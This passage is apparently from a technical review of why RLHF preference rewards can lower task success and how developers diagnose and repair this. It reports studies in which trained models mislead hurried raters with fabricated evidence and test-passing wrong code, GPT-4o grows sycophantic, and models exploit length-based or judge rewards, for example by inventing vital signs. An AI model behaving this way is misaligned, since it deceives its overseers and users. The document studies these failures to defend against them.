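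If the reference policy is updated during a run, the KL log can show small values throughout while the policy moves far from the original model, because each update resets the measured divergence to zero. DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps in its first reinforcement-learning stage, and kept most of the same settings in the final stage. Developers who update the reference policy should also log the divergence from a fixed copy of the original model.

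Developers sometimes knowingly accept a drop in task success. DeepSeek-AI also rewarded its model for keeping its reasoning in one language, measured by the proportion of words in that language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek-AI accepted the lower coding scores because the output was easier to read.

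### When raters can't see the failure

A diagnosis is reliable only if the task score is accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared raters' approval with checked correctness before and after training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages, and a programming model of similar size to solve algorithmic problems. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten minutes to judge a program, and could write and run their own tests on the programs.

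The question-answering runs used learned reward models, one trained on judgements of the same task and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. The programming run had no preference model. Its reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that raters relied on a few simple tests. The correlation between this reward and raters' judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between raters.

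| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the runs. If it had stayed exactly constant in the programming run, almost all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs, because approvals and errors rose by nearly the same amount. (The last column covers only the problems that both versions of the model got wrong.)

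The trained question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests raters tended to write. One of its wrong programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test a rater wrote.

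Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself. Correctness improved, and the models' wrong outputs misled raters far less often. This control is useful in any diagnosis because it shows that the training code can improve task success when the reward is based on correctness. The experiment used small models and raters working under time pressure, so the effect may differ in size in current systems. It does show that a team that gets its task score from hurried raters can record an improvement when there is none.

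OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

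That explanation describes a conflict between user approval and the intended behaviour. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. A combined reward's covariance with the task reward is the weighted sum of its components' covariances, so several changes that are harmless separately can together reverse its sign. OpenAI presented its account as an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the thumbs-up reward, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

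OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did its trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the model because users liked it. The user trial was weak evidence because it measured approval, which was close to what the new reward already encouraged.

### Robot policies and preferences about movement

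Robotics gives clearer examples of preferences that leave out the task, because success is easy to define. In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned diffusion policies, which generate a robot's next few movements by gradually removing noise from random values. The starting policies had learned their tasks from human demonstrations. For each new preference, a person labelled 1,024 pairs of individual states, and a reward model trained on those labels supplied the whole reward.

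One simulated task, Push-T, was to push a T-shaped block onto a target, with a preference for keeping the pusher out of one region of the workspace. The other task was to stack one block on another, with a preference for either a smaller horizontal offset or a smaller angle between the blocks.

| Task and preference | Success before | Success after | Average steps before | Average steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
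| Push-T, avoid a region | 98% | 90% | 58 | 120 |
| Stacking, smaller offset | 88% | 92% | 122 | 131 |
| Stacking, smaller angle | 88% | 96% | 122 | 118 |

Chen, Jha and colleagues attribute the gains in stacking to agreement between the preferences and the task. This is plausible, since a well-centred block is less likely to fall off. Optimising for the preferences raised task success even though the preference labels did not record it.

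The fall in Push-T is harder to classify. Success fell significantly with a low KL weight, and a higher weight brought performance closer to the starting policy's. Chen, Jha and colleagues conclude that the policy overfitted to the preference reward and forgot the original task, which the reward didn't include. That explanation makes neglect the cause, but they also note that the pusher had to take a longer route around the forbidden region, and the average trial took twice as many steps. Trials ended after 200 steps, so some may have failed because they ran out of time. In that case, avoiding the region conflicts with finishing on time, and a stronger KL penalty would improve success only by making the robot avoid the region less.

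Running the fine-tuned policy with a longer time limit would help to separate these explanations. If success recovered, the detour was the problem; otherwise, the policy had probably become worse at pushing. The changes in success are also small. Every success rate is a multiple of 2%, which would fit 50 trials per policy, and the drop in Push-T would then be four extra failures. In stacking, the effect of the KL weight was more complicated, so these experiments don't show that a stronger penalty generally protects success.

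### Forgetting outside the training prompts

A model can also get worse at tasks that the run never includes. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. The reinforcement-learning runs rewarded only success at the new task and had no KL penalty.

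Shenfeld and colleagues compared language models that had reached the same performance on a new task. Their scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed under reinforcement learning but dropped substantially under supervised fine-tuning. Forgetting followed the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. A quadratic curve in this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting for the language models and 96% for a small image classifier.

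Two further experiments suggest that the amount of change mattered more than the training method. In the image classifier, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning gave the same balance of accuracy and forgetting as reinforcement learning itself.

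Shenfeld and colleagues used KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the original model's outputs. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), reverses the two policies. When training eliminates one of two equally likely answers, the usual penalty is only 0.69 nats, as in the earlier two-answer example, but KL(π_ref ‖ π) is infinite. The penalty in a standard training log can therefore stay small while the policy loses behaviour it once had.

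Later tests found a weaker relationship. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between the same divergence and losses on other tasks, across several models, methods and datasets. Reinforcement learning again had smaller divergences and smaller losses than supervised fine-tuning, but a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the average divergence per token had a moderate positive correlation with forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another. Those correlations are imprecise because there were only six data points for each model and task. Divergence on the training prompts is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't replace testing other tasks.

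The limit has a theoretical explanation. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the loss on an earlier task by the divergence on that task's own data. A penalty on the current prompts therefore prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old. For a success rate, the inequality behind Wahi's earlier bound limits the change to √(KL/2). To guarantee a loss of no more than 5 percentage points, the divergence over the whole output, measured on the earlier task, would have to be at most 0.005 nats. Few useful runs will satisfy that, so developers need to measure the success rate directly.

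*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a more optimistic result for training towards a target distribution that explicitly keeps the old behaviour. If old and new behaviour overlap very little, KL-regularised updates can change the new behaviour while disturbing the old one by an exponentially small amount. In the carry-over example above, however, a single parameter controls behaviour on both kinds of prompt, so changing behaviour on one also changes it on the other. How well the result applies to a large neural network depends on how much its tasks share.

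Practical experience gives some support to the KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues cite OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained to follow instructions, as a case where KL regularisation also helped reduce forgetting. However, their own runs had no preference reward, so those runs are evidence about the side effects of training in general, not about conflicts between the two rewards.

### A large fall at a small logged divergence

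A small KL value in the log doesn't rule out a large behavioural change. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on yes-or-no legal questions. Their reward was not learned from preferences. It was a formula that counted citations, legal terms and words, with no term for the correct answer. They measured accuracy on 84 held-out questions early in the run:

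| Training step | Logged KL | Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

Sahoo and Shenk don't specify whether the logged KL is an average per token or a total per response. If it were a total, accuracy could differ from its starting value by at most √(KL/2), which is 2 percentage points at step 15 and 6 points at step 45. Measured accuracy fell by 17 points between those steps. Sampling error on 84 questions could account for some of the excess, but the logged KL is more likely to be a per-token average. Responses averaged 136 tokens near the start of training and reached the limit of 256 by the end, so a per-token value of 0.00725 would mean a total of roughly 1 to 1.9 nats.

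By the end of the run, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen from 50.0% to 7.2%. Most responses no longer contained an answer, and the share with a properly formatted answer had fallen from 90.0% to 10.9%. The instructions asked for the answer on the last line, but the reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, more than would fit within the 256-token limit. The model therefore wrote up to the limit, and the code cut off the response before the answer.

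The reward formula contains nothing about correctness, so on its own it looks like pure neglect, but the length limit turns the neglect into a conflict. Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal strategy if the counted features are unrelated to whether the model answers. Answering is equally good under that assumption, so the tilted policy would answer as often as the reference policy did. The assumption fails here because the length limit makes long responses less likely to contain an answer.

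Sahoo and Shenk suggest evaluating the trained model with a larger token limit to find out whether it had learned to avoid answering or ran out of tokens. Accuracy among the answered questions doesn't show whether the model kept its legal reasoning ability. On the larger set, this accuracy rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but the second figure is based on only 35 answers, and on the smaller set one of five answers was correct. The study used only one model and one training run.

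Two of its monitoring measures would have given little warning. One scored how much a response looked like a lawyer's work. That score depended mostly on length, which the reward was already increasing, so it approached its maximum as accuracy collapsed. A monitor's score will tend to rise with the reward when both use the same features.

The other was a running correlation between the training reward and a task score of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The correlation stayed near zero. When a model is close to chance on yes-or-no questions, its average task score hardly changes if it stops answering. On the larger set, the average score fell only from 0.10 to 0.03, while the proportion of correct responses fell by 43 percentage points. The monitoring score should count a missing answer as a failure if it would be one in use.

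### Measuring the covariance during a run

Researchers can estimate how much of a fall comes from conflict by extending the covariance identity to real checkpoints. GRPO already draws several outputs per training prompt and scores them with the preference reward, so the only extra work is to label task success. For each prompt, the developers compute the covariance of the two rewards and the variance of the preference reward, then average each over the prompts. If the policy moves by a small tilt, then

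expected change in task success = ( average covariance / average variance ) × change in preference reward

Suppose the preference reward rises by 0.5 between two checkpoints, the average variance is 1 and the average covariance is −0.04. The predicted fall in success is then 2 percentage points. If success actually fell by 10 points on the same prompts, conflict between the two rewards on the sampled outputs explains only about a fifth of it. The rest may come from noise, carry-over between prompts or rare outputs missing from the sample.

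Labelling 4,000 outputs can give a useful estimate of the average covariance. With eight outputs for each of 500 prompts, scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a success rate near 70%, the standard error is about 0.008. The developers should measure the covariance at both checkpoints, because its sign may change between them. Sahoo and Shenk's running correlation can't replace this average, because it pooled outputs from different prompts.

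The formula assumes that training changes the policy only by tilting it towards higher scores. A control run can test for other changes by shuffling the preference scores among the outputs for each prompt, which keeps their average and spread but removes any connection with the content. If task success falls about as much as in the original run at a similar divergence, noisy optimisation is probably responsible. If it falls only with the real scores, the cause is what the reward favours, either because that conflicts directly with the task reward or because it creates a habit that carries over to other prompts.

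To look for carry-over, developers need evaluation prompts from tasks outside the run. On these prompts, they should measure task success and the divergence from the original model, in both directions if possible. They should also check whether the outputs have changed in length, format or tone in the same way as on the training prompts. They can also reweight samples from the reference policy, as described earlier. If this predicts steady success on an evaluation prompt but the trained model fails, the exact optimum for that prompt is unlikely to explain the failure.

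The preference reward alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart, because it can rise in all of them. Lambert and Calandra warn that using extra compute to find stable runs with rising reward makes a mismatch more likely, because the search selects for reward rather than task success.

The patterns below are starting points for an investigation, and task success can fall for more than one reason in the same run. The preference reward is rising in every row. The covariance is calculated within each training prompt and then averaged across prompts. Task labels are reliable unless stated otherwise.

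| KL on training prompts | Task score on training prompts | Task score on other prompts | Output length | Running covariance | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises, then levels off | Rises | Steady | Steady | Positive | The preference reward is helping |
| Rises | Rises, then falls | May fall | May change | Positive, then negative | Conflict that begins at stronger optimisation |
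| Rises | Falls from the start | May fall | May change | Negative from the start | Conflict on common outputs |
| Rises | Falls, and also falls with shuffled scores | May fall | Little consistent change | Near zero | Neglect with noisy optimisation |
| Small or moderate | Steady | Falls | Often changes on both sets | Near zero | Neglect with carry-over or forgetting |
| Small per token, larger per output | Falls sharply, with many missing answers | Falls under the same token limit | Near the limit | Negative if missing answers count as failures | The length limit is cutting off answers |
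| Rises | Rater approval rises, but checked correctness doesn't | Same split between approval and correctness | May change | Positive with raters' labels, near zero or negative with checked labels | Raters are approving wrong outputs |
| Returns to zero at intervals | Falls gradually | May fall | May change | Any sign | Reference updates are hiding the total divergence |

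## Repairing the preference reward

If task success falls because the two rewards conflict, developers can correct the preference reward and train again with the same objective. They can label the outputs that training now favours, choose more carefully which outputs to label, lower the scores of outputs whose reward is uncertain, or subtract a penalty for a known fault. These repairs do little about neglect, because even an accurate preference reward can have side effects on skills it doesn't measure. Constraints and added task rewards address these side effects more directly.

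### Retraining on the current policy's outputs

In each round of iterated RLHF, people label outputs from the latest policy, and developers use the labels to train a new reward model and then a new policy.

New labels help because they cover the outputs that the last round made common. In the earlier model with 1% bad outputs, 2% of random pairs contain one good and one bad output, and each of these pairs is evidence against the error. Once training has progressed until half of the policy's outputs are bad, the share of such pairs rises to 50%.

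In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this process and compared options for three design choices: which labels to train on, which reward models to use, and where to start the policy. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled outputs for 1,000 instructions per round. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so in some runs the policy moved more than 200 nats from the reference policy.

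Combining the labels from all rounds gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats of KL divergence. Mixing old and new labels, while keeping the total to one round's worth, did slightly better than using only the newest labels. All three approaches greatly improved on the first round, where the policy's gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. The fourth-round policies' scores stayed positive even at high divergence.

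The reward models trained on the newest labels had no more training data than the first-round model, so the improvement can't come only from a larger dataset. But the first round may have been an easy baseline, because its 1,000 comparisons were fewer than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance.

For the second choice, Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of the reward models from all rounds, averaging their weights into a single model, and taking the lowest score from any model. Neither averaging method clearly beat using the newest reward model alone. By the fourth round, with reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the results from combining all the labels.

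Restarting from the original model in every round was the most reliable choice of starting policy. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. With the same method of choosing labels, policies that restarted from the original model improved every round.

The tilted policy helps to explain this. If round two starts from the first tilted policy and measures the KL penalty from there, its exact optimum is

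π₂(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( s · ( r₁(y) + r₂(y) ) )

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rounds' preference rewards. The error in r₁ is still in the exponent. Suppose r₁ overrates bad outputs by one point, r₂ correctly scores them one point below good ones, and s is 4.6. The first round raises the share of bad outputs from 1% to 50%. Continuing from that policy only brings it back to 1%, while restarting from the reference policy cuts it to 0.01%. Real training has a further difficulty, because a policy that has almost stopped producing good outputs rarely samples one to reinforce.

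Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights. Average gold reward rose steadily over the rounds, but the most severely overoptimised runs didn't recover.

The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Average scores also did not show the full mismatch. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of preference and gold scores, the mismatch grew again at high divergence in every round.

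The labels came from the gold reward, so they were correct by definition, and the experiment gives no evidence that retraining corrects a bias in the raters. If people favour answers that agree with them, each round gives the reward model more examples of that preference. Each four-round run also took about 35 hours on one GPU with these small models, and a real project would have to pay people for new labels each round.

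### Choosing which outputs to label

Developers can instead try to find the errors before the main training run. They label a small set of outputs, use the labels to repair the reward, and then train the policy once. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose a method called envelope sampling for choosing which outputs to label.

Let r′ be the repaired reward, t the task reward, and ρ the distribution from which the developers draw outputs to label. The regret here is the loss in the KL-regularised objective, measured with the task reward, from training on r′ instead of t. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

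regret ≤ (s/2) · C · Var_ρ(t − r′)

The variance is the remaining error on outputs like those the developers labelled. C is a worst-case measure of coverage. Each reward on the straight line between r′ and t has a corresponding tilted policy, and C is the largest factor by which any of these policies makes an output more common than it is under ρ.

The proof starts from the fact that the regret equals KL(π_r′ ‖ π_t)/s, where the two policies are those tilted by r′ and t. Let π_u be the policy tilted by the reward a fraction u of the way from r′ to t. Differentiating the log-normaliser twice along this line gives

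KL(π_r′ ‖ π_t) = s² · ∫₀¹ (1 − u) · Var_u(t − r′) du

where Var_u is the variance under π_u. Each of these variances is at most C times the variance under ρ, and the integral of 1 − u is ½, which gives the bound.

In the rare-bad-output model, suppose half the policy's outputs would still be bad under the repaired reward. With labels from the reference policy, C is 50, because bad outputs would become 50 times more common than in the labelled sample. If half the labelled outputs were bad, C would be about 2, and the same remaining variance would allow only 1/25 as much regret.

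#### Building the envelope

The developers don't know t, so they can't calculate C. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that both t and r′ lie within a set distance of the original preference reward r. For each output, they find the highest probability that any reward within that distance could give it after tilting. These maximum probabilities form the envelope, and dividing them by their sum gives the sampling distribution.

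This distribution has the smallest possible worst-case C. For any ρ, the worst-case C is the largest ratio of the envelope to ρ. The largest ratio can't be smaller than the average ratio under ρ, which is the sum of the envelope. The largest and average ratios are equal only when ρ is proportional to the envelope.

Let q be an output's probability under the policy tilted by r. The reward that makes this output most likely raises its score alone, by as much as the assumption allows. If that amount is σ, the odds grow by a factor of exp(s · σ), and the envelope is

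q / ( q + (1 − q) · exp(−s · σ) ), where σ = min( M / √(q(1 − q)), S )

M limits the standard deviation of the correction to r, measured under the tilted policy, and S limits its range.

Suppose only two outputs are possible, with tilted probabilities of 90% and 10%, and s · σ is 3 for both. Their envelope values are 0.994 and 0.691, so 59% of the labels go to the common output and 41% to the rare one. The method therefore labels both the outputs that optimisation favours and those that a modest change in the reward could make common.

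#### Drawing the sample

The developers first train a policy against the unrepaired reward. They draw an output from this policy, compute q from the model's token probabilities, and accept the output with probability exp(−s · S) times the ratio of the output's envelope value to q. They repeat the sampling until they have accepted enough outputs to label. After repairing the reward, they train again from the reference policy.

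In the two-output example with s · S = 3, the method accepts the common output 5.5% of the time and the rare one 34% of the time, so each label takes about 12 draws. The number of draws can grow exponentially with s · S. In some of Dandapanthula and colleagues' sycophancy settings, accepting one output was expected to take more than 10 billion draws. An alternative is to add a bonus to the reward and train a policy that produces envelope samples directly. This worked in small problems where the result could be checked against the exact answer, but Dandapanthula and colleagues have not yet shown that it works for ordinary text generation.

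#### Results on sycophancy and clinical notes

In the trivia test described earlier, labelling 256 draws from the starting model left the tilted policy's error above 33%. Labelling 256 envelope draws, about half of which were wrong answers, reduced the error to 2.1%, below the starting model's 3.1%. Labelling every answer at least once took about 450 envelope draws on average, but more than 14,000 from the starting model.

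Each label in this experiment corrected one answer to one question and did not carry over to other questions. With 64 envelope draws, about one per question, the error was still 20.3%. A reward model that generalises from its labels might need fewer labels, but it could also generalise wrongly.

In the clinical-note experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues compared three sources for the eight labelled notes used to revise the judge's instructions. One source was the policy trained on the original judge's scores. The table gives results after 64 training updates, pooled over three runs.

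| Source of the eight notes | Quality rating | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.589 | 29 of 192 | 6.72 |
| Policy trained on the original judge | 0.680 | 1 of 192 | 3.56 |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 4 of 192 | 4.62 |

One of the envelope notes shows why these labels were useful. The doctor had said only that the patient's vital signs looked normal, but the note listed an exact blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and other measurements. The original judge gave it full marks. In the first of the three runs, the instructions written from envelope notes called for a score of zero for any invented set of measurements. Those written from reference notes also discouraged invention, but mostly limited the affected section to partial credit.

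After 128 updates, 1.0% of notes from the envelope version contained three or more invented vital signs, compared with 19.8% from the version repaired with reference notes. The envelope version's average quality was 0.658, against 0.651 for the untrained model. The envelope repair therefore prevented a serious decline, but its gain over the untrained model is too small to distinguish from chance.

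The table also gives little reason to prefer the envelope to the simpler method of labelling the optimised policy's own outputs. Of the 24 notes selected, 17 were the same under both methods, because Dandapanthula and colleagues had tuned the envelope to accept about 80% of draws.

The envelope did much better in a simulation with four rare bad outputs, which the preference reward overrated with scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At s = 2, a three-point lead multiplies the odds by about 400, so the optimised policy produced almost only the one scored 8. Labelling its outputs left the other three errors unrepaired, while the envelope covered all four. Repeated rounds of retraining would probably find them all too, but one at a time.

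#### The closeness assumption

Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually can't check whether the task reward lies within the assumed distance of the preference reward. In the simulation, they set M and S using the true reward, which a real project doesn't have. In the clinical experiment, the judge's scores lay between 0 and 1, but they chose S between 2 and 256 to reach the desired acceptance rate, so S was a sampler setting rather than an estimate of the judge's error.

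If the assumption is false, the labels may still be useful, but the guarantee does not apply. The labels must also be more reliable than the original preference judgements, as in the earlier test before training.

### Scoring uncertain outputs low

If new labels are too expensive, developers can make the reward model's scores more conservative for outputs unlike those it was trained on. A common approach is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use differences between their scores as a sign of uncertainty.

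The policy can train on the ensemble's average score, its lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose three reward models agree on A, B and C in the earlier four-output example, but two give the rare wrong answer D its inflated score of 2 and the third gives it −1. At s = 3, task success is 94% with the average score and 99.7% with the lowest score. If all three give D a 2, success is 44% with either method, the same as with a single reward model.

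Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested ensembles as a remedy in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Wolf and colleagues note that averaging brought only limited improvement there, so they included the lowest score in their own study. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Reward models in an ensemble can share an error because they usually have the same training labels and start from the same language model. They may differ only in the order of the training examples and the random initial values of the last layer. Suppose model i's error on an output is

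error_i = b + e_i

where b is common to all the models and the e_i are independent, with variance v. Averaging n models reduces the variance of the second part to v/n but leaves b unchanged. The disagreement between the models reveals only v. If every rater favours confident answers, or if the labels never include an invented source, all the models may make the same mistake and appear certain.

Training reward models on different data should make their errors less alike. Wolf and colleagues' reward models came from different rounds, so they had learned from different policies' outputs. Averaging the smaller models still gave no clear advantage, so different data alone isn't enough to make averaging help.

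Using the lowest score can also undervalue good outputs. With four models and independent normal errors, the lowest score averages about one standard deviation below the mean. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for familiar outputs and 1 for unusual ones, an unusual output must be about 0.9 points better to get the same score. The policy may then avoid a real improvement because few labels cover it.

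#### A pessimistic reward model

PET, short for pessimistic reward fine-tuning, applies the same caution to a single reward model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and continue training it to minimise

( average score of best-of-n outputs − average score of reference outputs ) + w · preference loss

At each step, the code uses the current scores to pick a best-of-n output for each prompt. It then adjusts the reward model to lower that output's score relative to an ordinary output, while still fitting the preference labels. The weight w determines how closely the model must fit them.

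The preference loss penalises lowering the scores that the labels support. If a chosen output scores three points above a rejected one, reducing the gap to one point raises the loss on that pair from 0.05 to 0.31. Lowering the score of an output unlike any in the labelled data hardly changes the loss, so high scores without support in the data fall the furthest.

Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling does nearly as well on the resulting reward as on any other reward in the model class, provided the labelled data cover the policy being compared. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N labelled comparisons. The proof assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward model can represent their true preferences. The result does not cover a task reward that differs from those preferences.

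The main experiment used models of 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. A 32-billion-parameter language model judged each summary against one written by a person. Xu and colleagues trained policies with PPO on the ordinary and pessimistic rewards, with and without a KL penalty:

| Reward | KL penalty | Win rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
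| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the penalty, training on the ordinary reward led to a collapse, but training on the pessimistic reward did not. This is good evidence that PET removed errors that the policy would otherwise have exploited. It also shows that a policy can move very far from its starting point and still perform well.

The table doesn't show that PET is better than an ordinary KL penalty. Establishing a difference of 0.6 percentage points would take tens of thousands of judged summaries. With the penalty, the pessimistic reward gave a worse result than the ordinary one at a similar divergence. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that combining the two methods makes training too cautious. PET may instead have made the reward less accurate near the reference policy. A sweep over penalty weights would help distinguish the two explanations.

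PET had a clearer advantage with best-of-n sampling. With 64 samples, the win rate was 39.2% using the pessimistic reward and 32.0% using the ordinary one. With 16, 32 and 128 samples, the advantage was between 2.6 and 9.8 percentage points.

A second task was to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. The same model labelled the preferences and gave the final score, so the task reward was known exactly. PPO on the pessimistic reward scored 98.3%, against 95.0% for DPO, 91.8% for PPO with an ordinary reward and KL penalty, and 89.6% for the starting model.

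PET corrects only the errors its search can find. Xu and colleagues used n = 64 when training the reward for the PPO experiments, and best-of-64 sampling moves at most 3.2 nats from the starting policy. The PPO policy moved 114 nats. Its success suggests that the reward model generalised beyond the outputs searched during training, but the proof doesn't cover that policy. Developers who remove the KL penalty should still check task success throughout the run.

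PET also does not correct a fault that the labels support. If raters regularly prefer answers that agree with a false belief, lowering those answers' scores increases the preference loss, so the training objective favours keeping the bias.

### Subtracting a penalty for a known fault

When developers know which behaviour the reward scores too highly, they can correct that score directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such correction for sycophancy. They find the policy with the smallest KL divergence to the ordinary tilted policy, among all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the reference policy does.

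Suppose a prompt contains a false belief. The reference policy agrees with the belief with probability p₁ and corrects it with probability p₀. Let q_s be the probability that the tilted policy agrees with it. If q_s ≤ p₁, the tilted policy already meets the condition and needs no correction.

If q_s is greater than p₁, we can split the divergence from the tilted policy into two parts, one from changing the probability of agreement and one from changing the relative probabilities of answers within the agreeing and correcting groups. The condition doesn't restrict these relative probabilities, so the best policy leaves them unchanged and lowers the probability of agreement only as far as necessary, to p₁.

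As before, let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(s · r) over the agreeing and correcting reference outputs. The tilted policy's odds of agreement are

q_s / (1 − q_s) = (p₁ / p₀) · (m₁ / m₀)

Subtracting a penalty c from the score of every agreeing answer multiplies these odds by exp(−s · c). To return them to p₁/p₀, we need exp(−s · c) = m₀/m₁. The agreement penalty is therefore

c = max( 0, (1/s) · log( m₁ / m₀ ) )

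For small s, c is approximately the difference between the two groups' average scores.

Suppose the reference policy agrees with the false belief in 40% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Half the answers of each kind are clear and half are muddled. A clear answer scores 2 if it agrees and 1 if it corrects the mistake, and a muddled answer scores 0. The last column shows how often the corrected policy gives a clear answer of either kind.

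| s | Agreement without the penalty | Agreement penalty | Agreement with the penalty | Clear answers with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | – | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 0.81 | 40% | 79% |
| 2 | 82% | 0.95 | 40% | 92% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.98 | 40% | 97% |

The penalty keeps most of the benefit of the preference reward, since the policy still learns to write clearly. The size of the penalty needed also depends on s. The difference in average scores is 0.5, but a penalty of that size would leave agreement at 74% when s = 3. Developers who change β therefore need to recalculate the penalty.

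The penalty stops sycophancy from increasing, but developers would need a larger one to reduce it below its starting level. In the example at s = 2, increasing the penalty by one point would cut agreement from 40% to about 8%. How far developers should go beyond the smallest correction depends on how much they value accuracy compared with the other qualities the reward measures.

Training with the penalty requires a detector to identify whether each output agrees with the user and whether the user's belief is false, because agreement is the right response when the belief is true. Some outputs are hard to classify, such as a reply that praises the user's reasoning before correcting the conclusion.

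Agreement can still rise substantially with a fairly accurate detector. Suppose the detector misses 10% of the agreeing answers in the example, whether clear or muddled, and never flags a correction. At s = 2, agreement rises to 51% instead of staying at 40%, and at s = 3 it reaches 65%. The missed answers keep their inflated scores, so stronger optimisation makes them more common. A detector that matches only phrases such as "you're right" could teach the policy to agree in other words.

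Shapira and colleagues' experiments support the diagnosis but don't test whether training with the penalty works. A fair test would train policies with and without it, then have people who can't see the detector's decisions judge the responses for agreement and accuracy. The test should also include prompts with true beliefs, since a policy that always contradicts the user would look successful on prompts with false ones.

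## Changing the objective or the penalty

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and change the rest of the objective. They can add a task reward, replace the KL penalty with one that penalises rare outputs more strongly, apply the penalty only to doubtful scores, or limit how much extreme scores contribute.

### Adding a checkable task reward

If a program can check the result, the training code can score every output on both rewards and combine them. A weighted sum adds w points for success, so training maximises r + w · t. A gate gives preference reward only to outputs that succeed. In the version below, a success earns 1 + r and a failure earns 0. Constrained training maximises r while requiring average task success to stay at or above a floor.

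Here are the first two applied to the earlier four-output example:

| Output | Reference probability | Task reward | Preference reward | Sum, w = 0.5 | Sum, w = 1 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 30% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 38% | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 2% | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

At s = 3, where optimising the preference reward alone cuts success from 60% to 44%, the exact optimum of each objective is as follows:

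| Objective | Task success | Mean preference reward | Share of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward alone | 44% | 1.54 | 56% |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 78% | 1.18 | 22% |
| Weighted sum, w = 1 | 94% | 1.01 | 6% |
| Gate | 99.7% | 0.95 | 0.02% |
| Constraint, at least 60% success | 60% | 1.37 | 40% |
| Constraint, at least 90% success | 90% | 1.06 | 10% |

Every remedy gives up preference reward, because D was the source of much of it.

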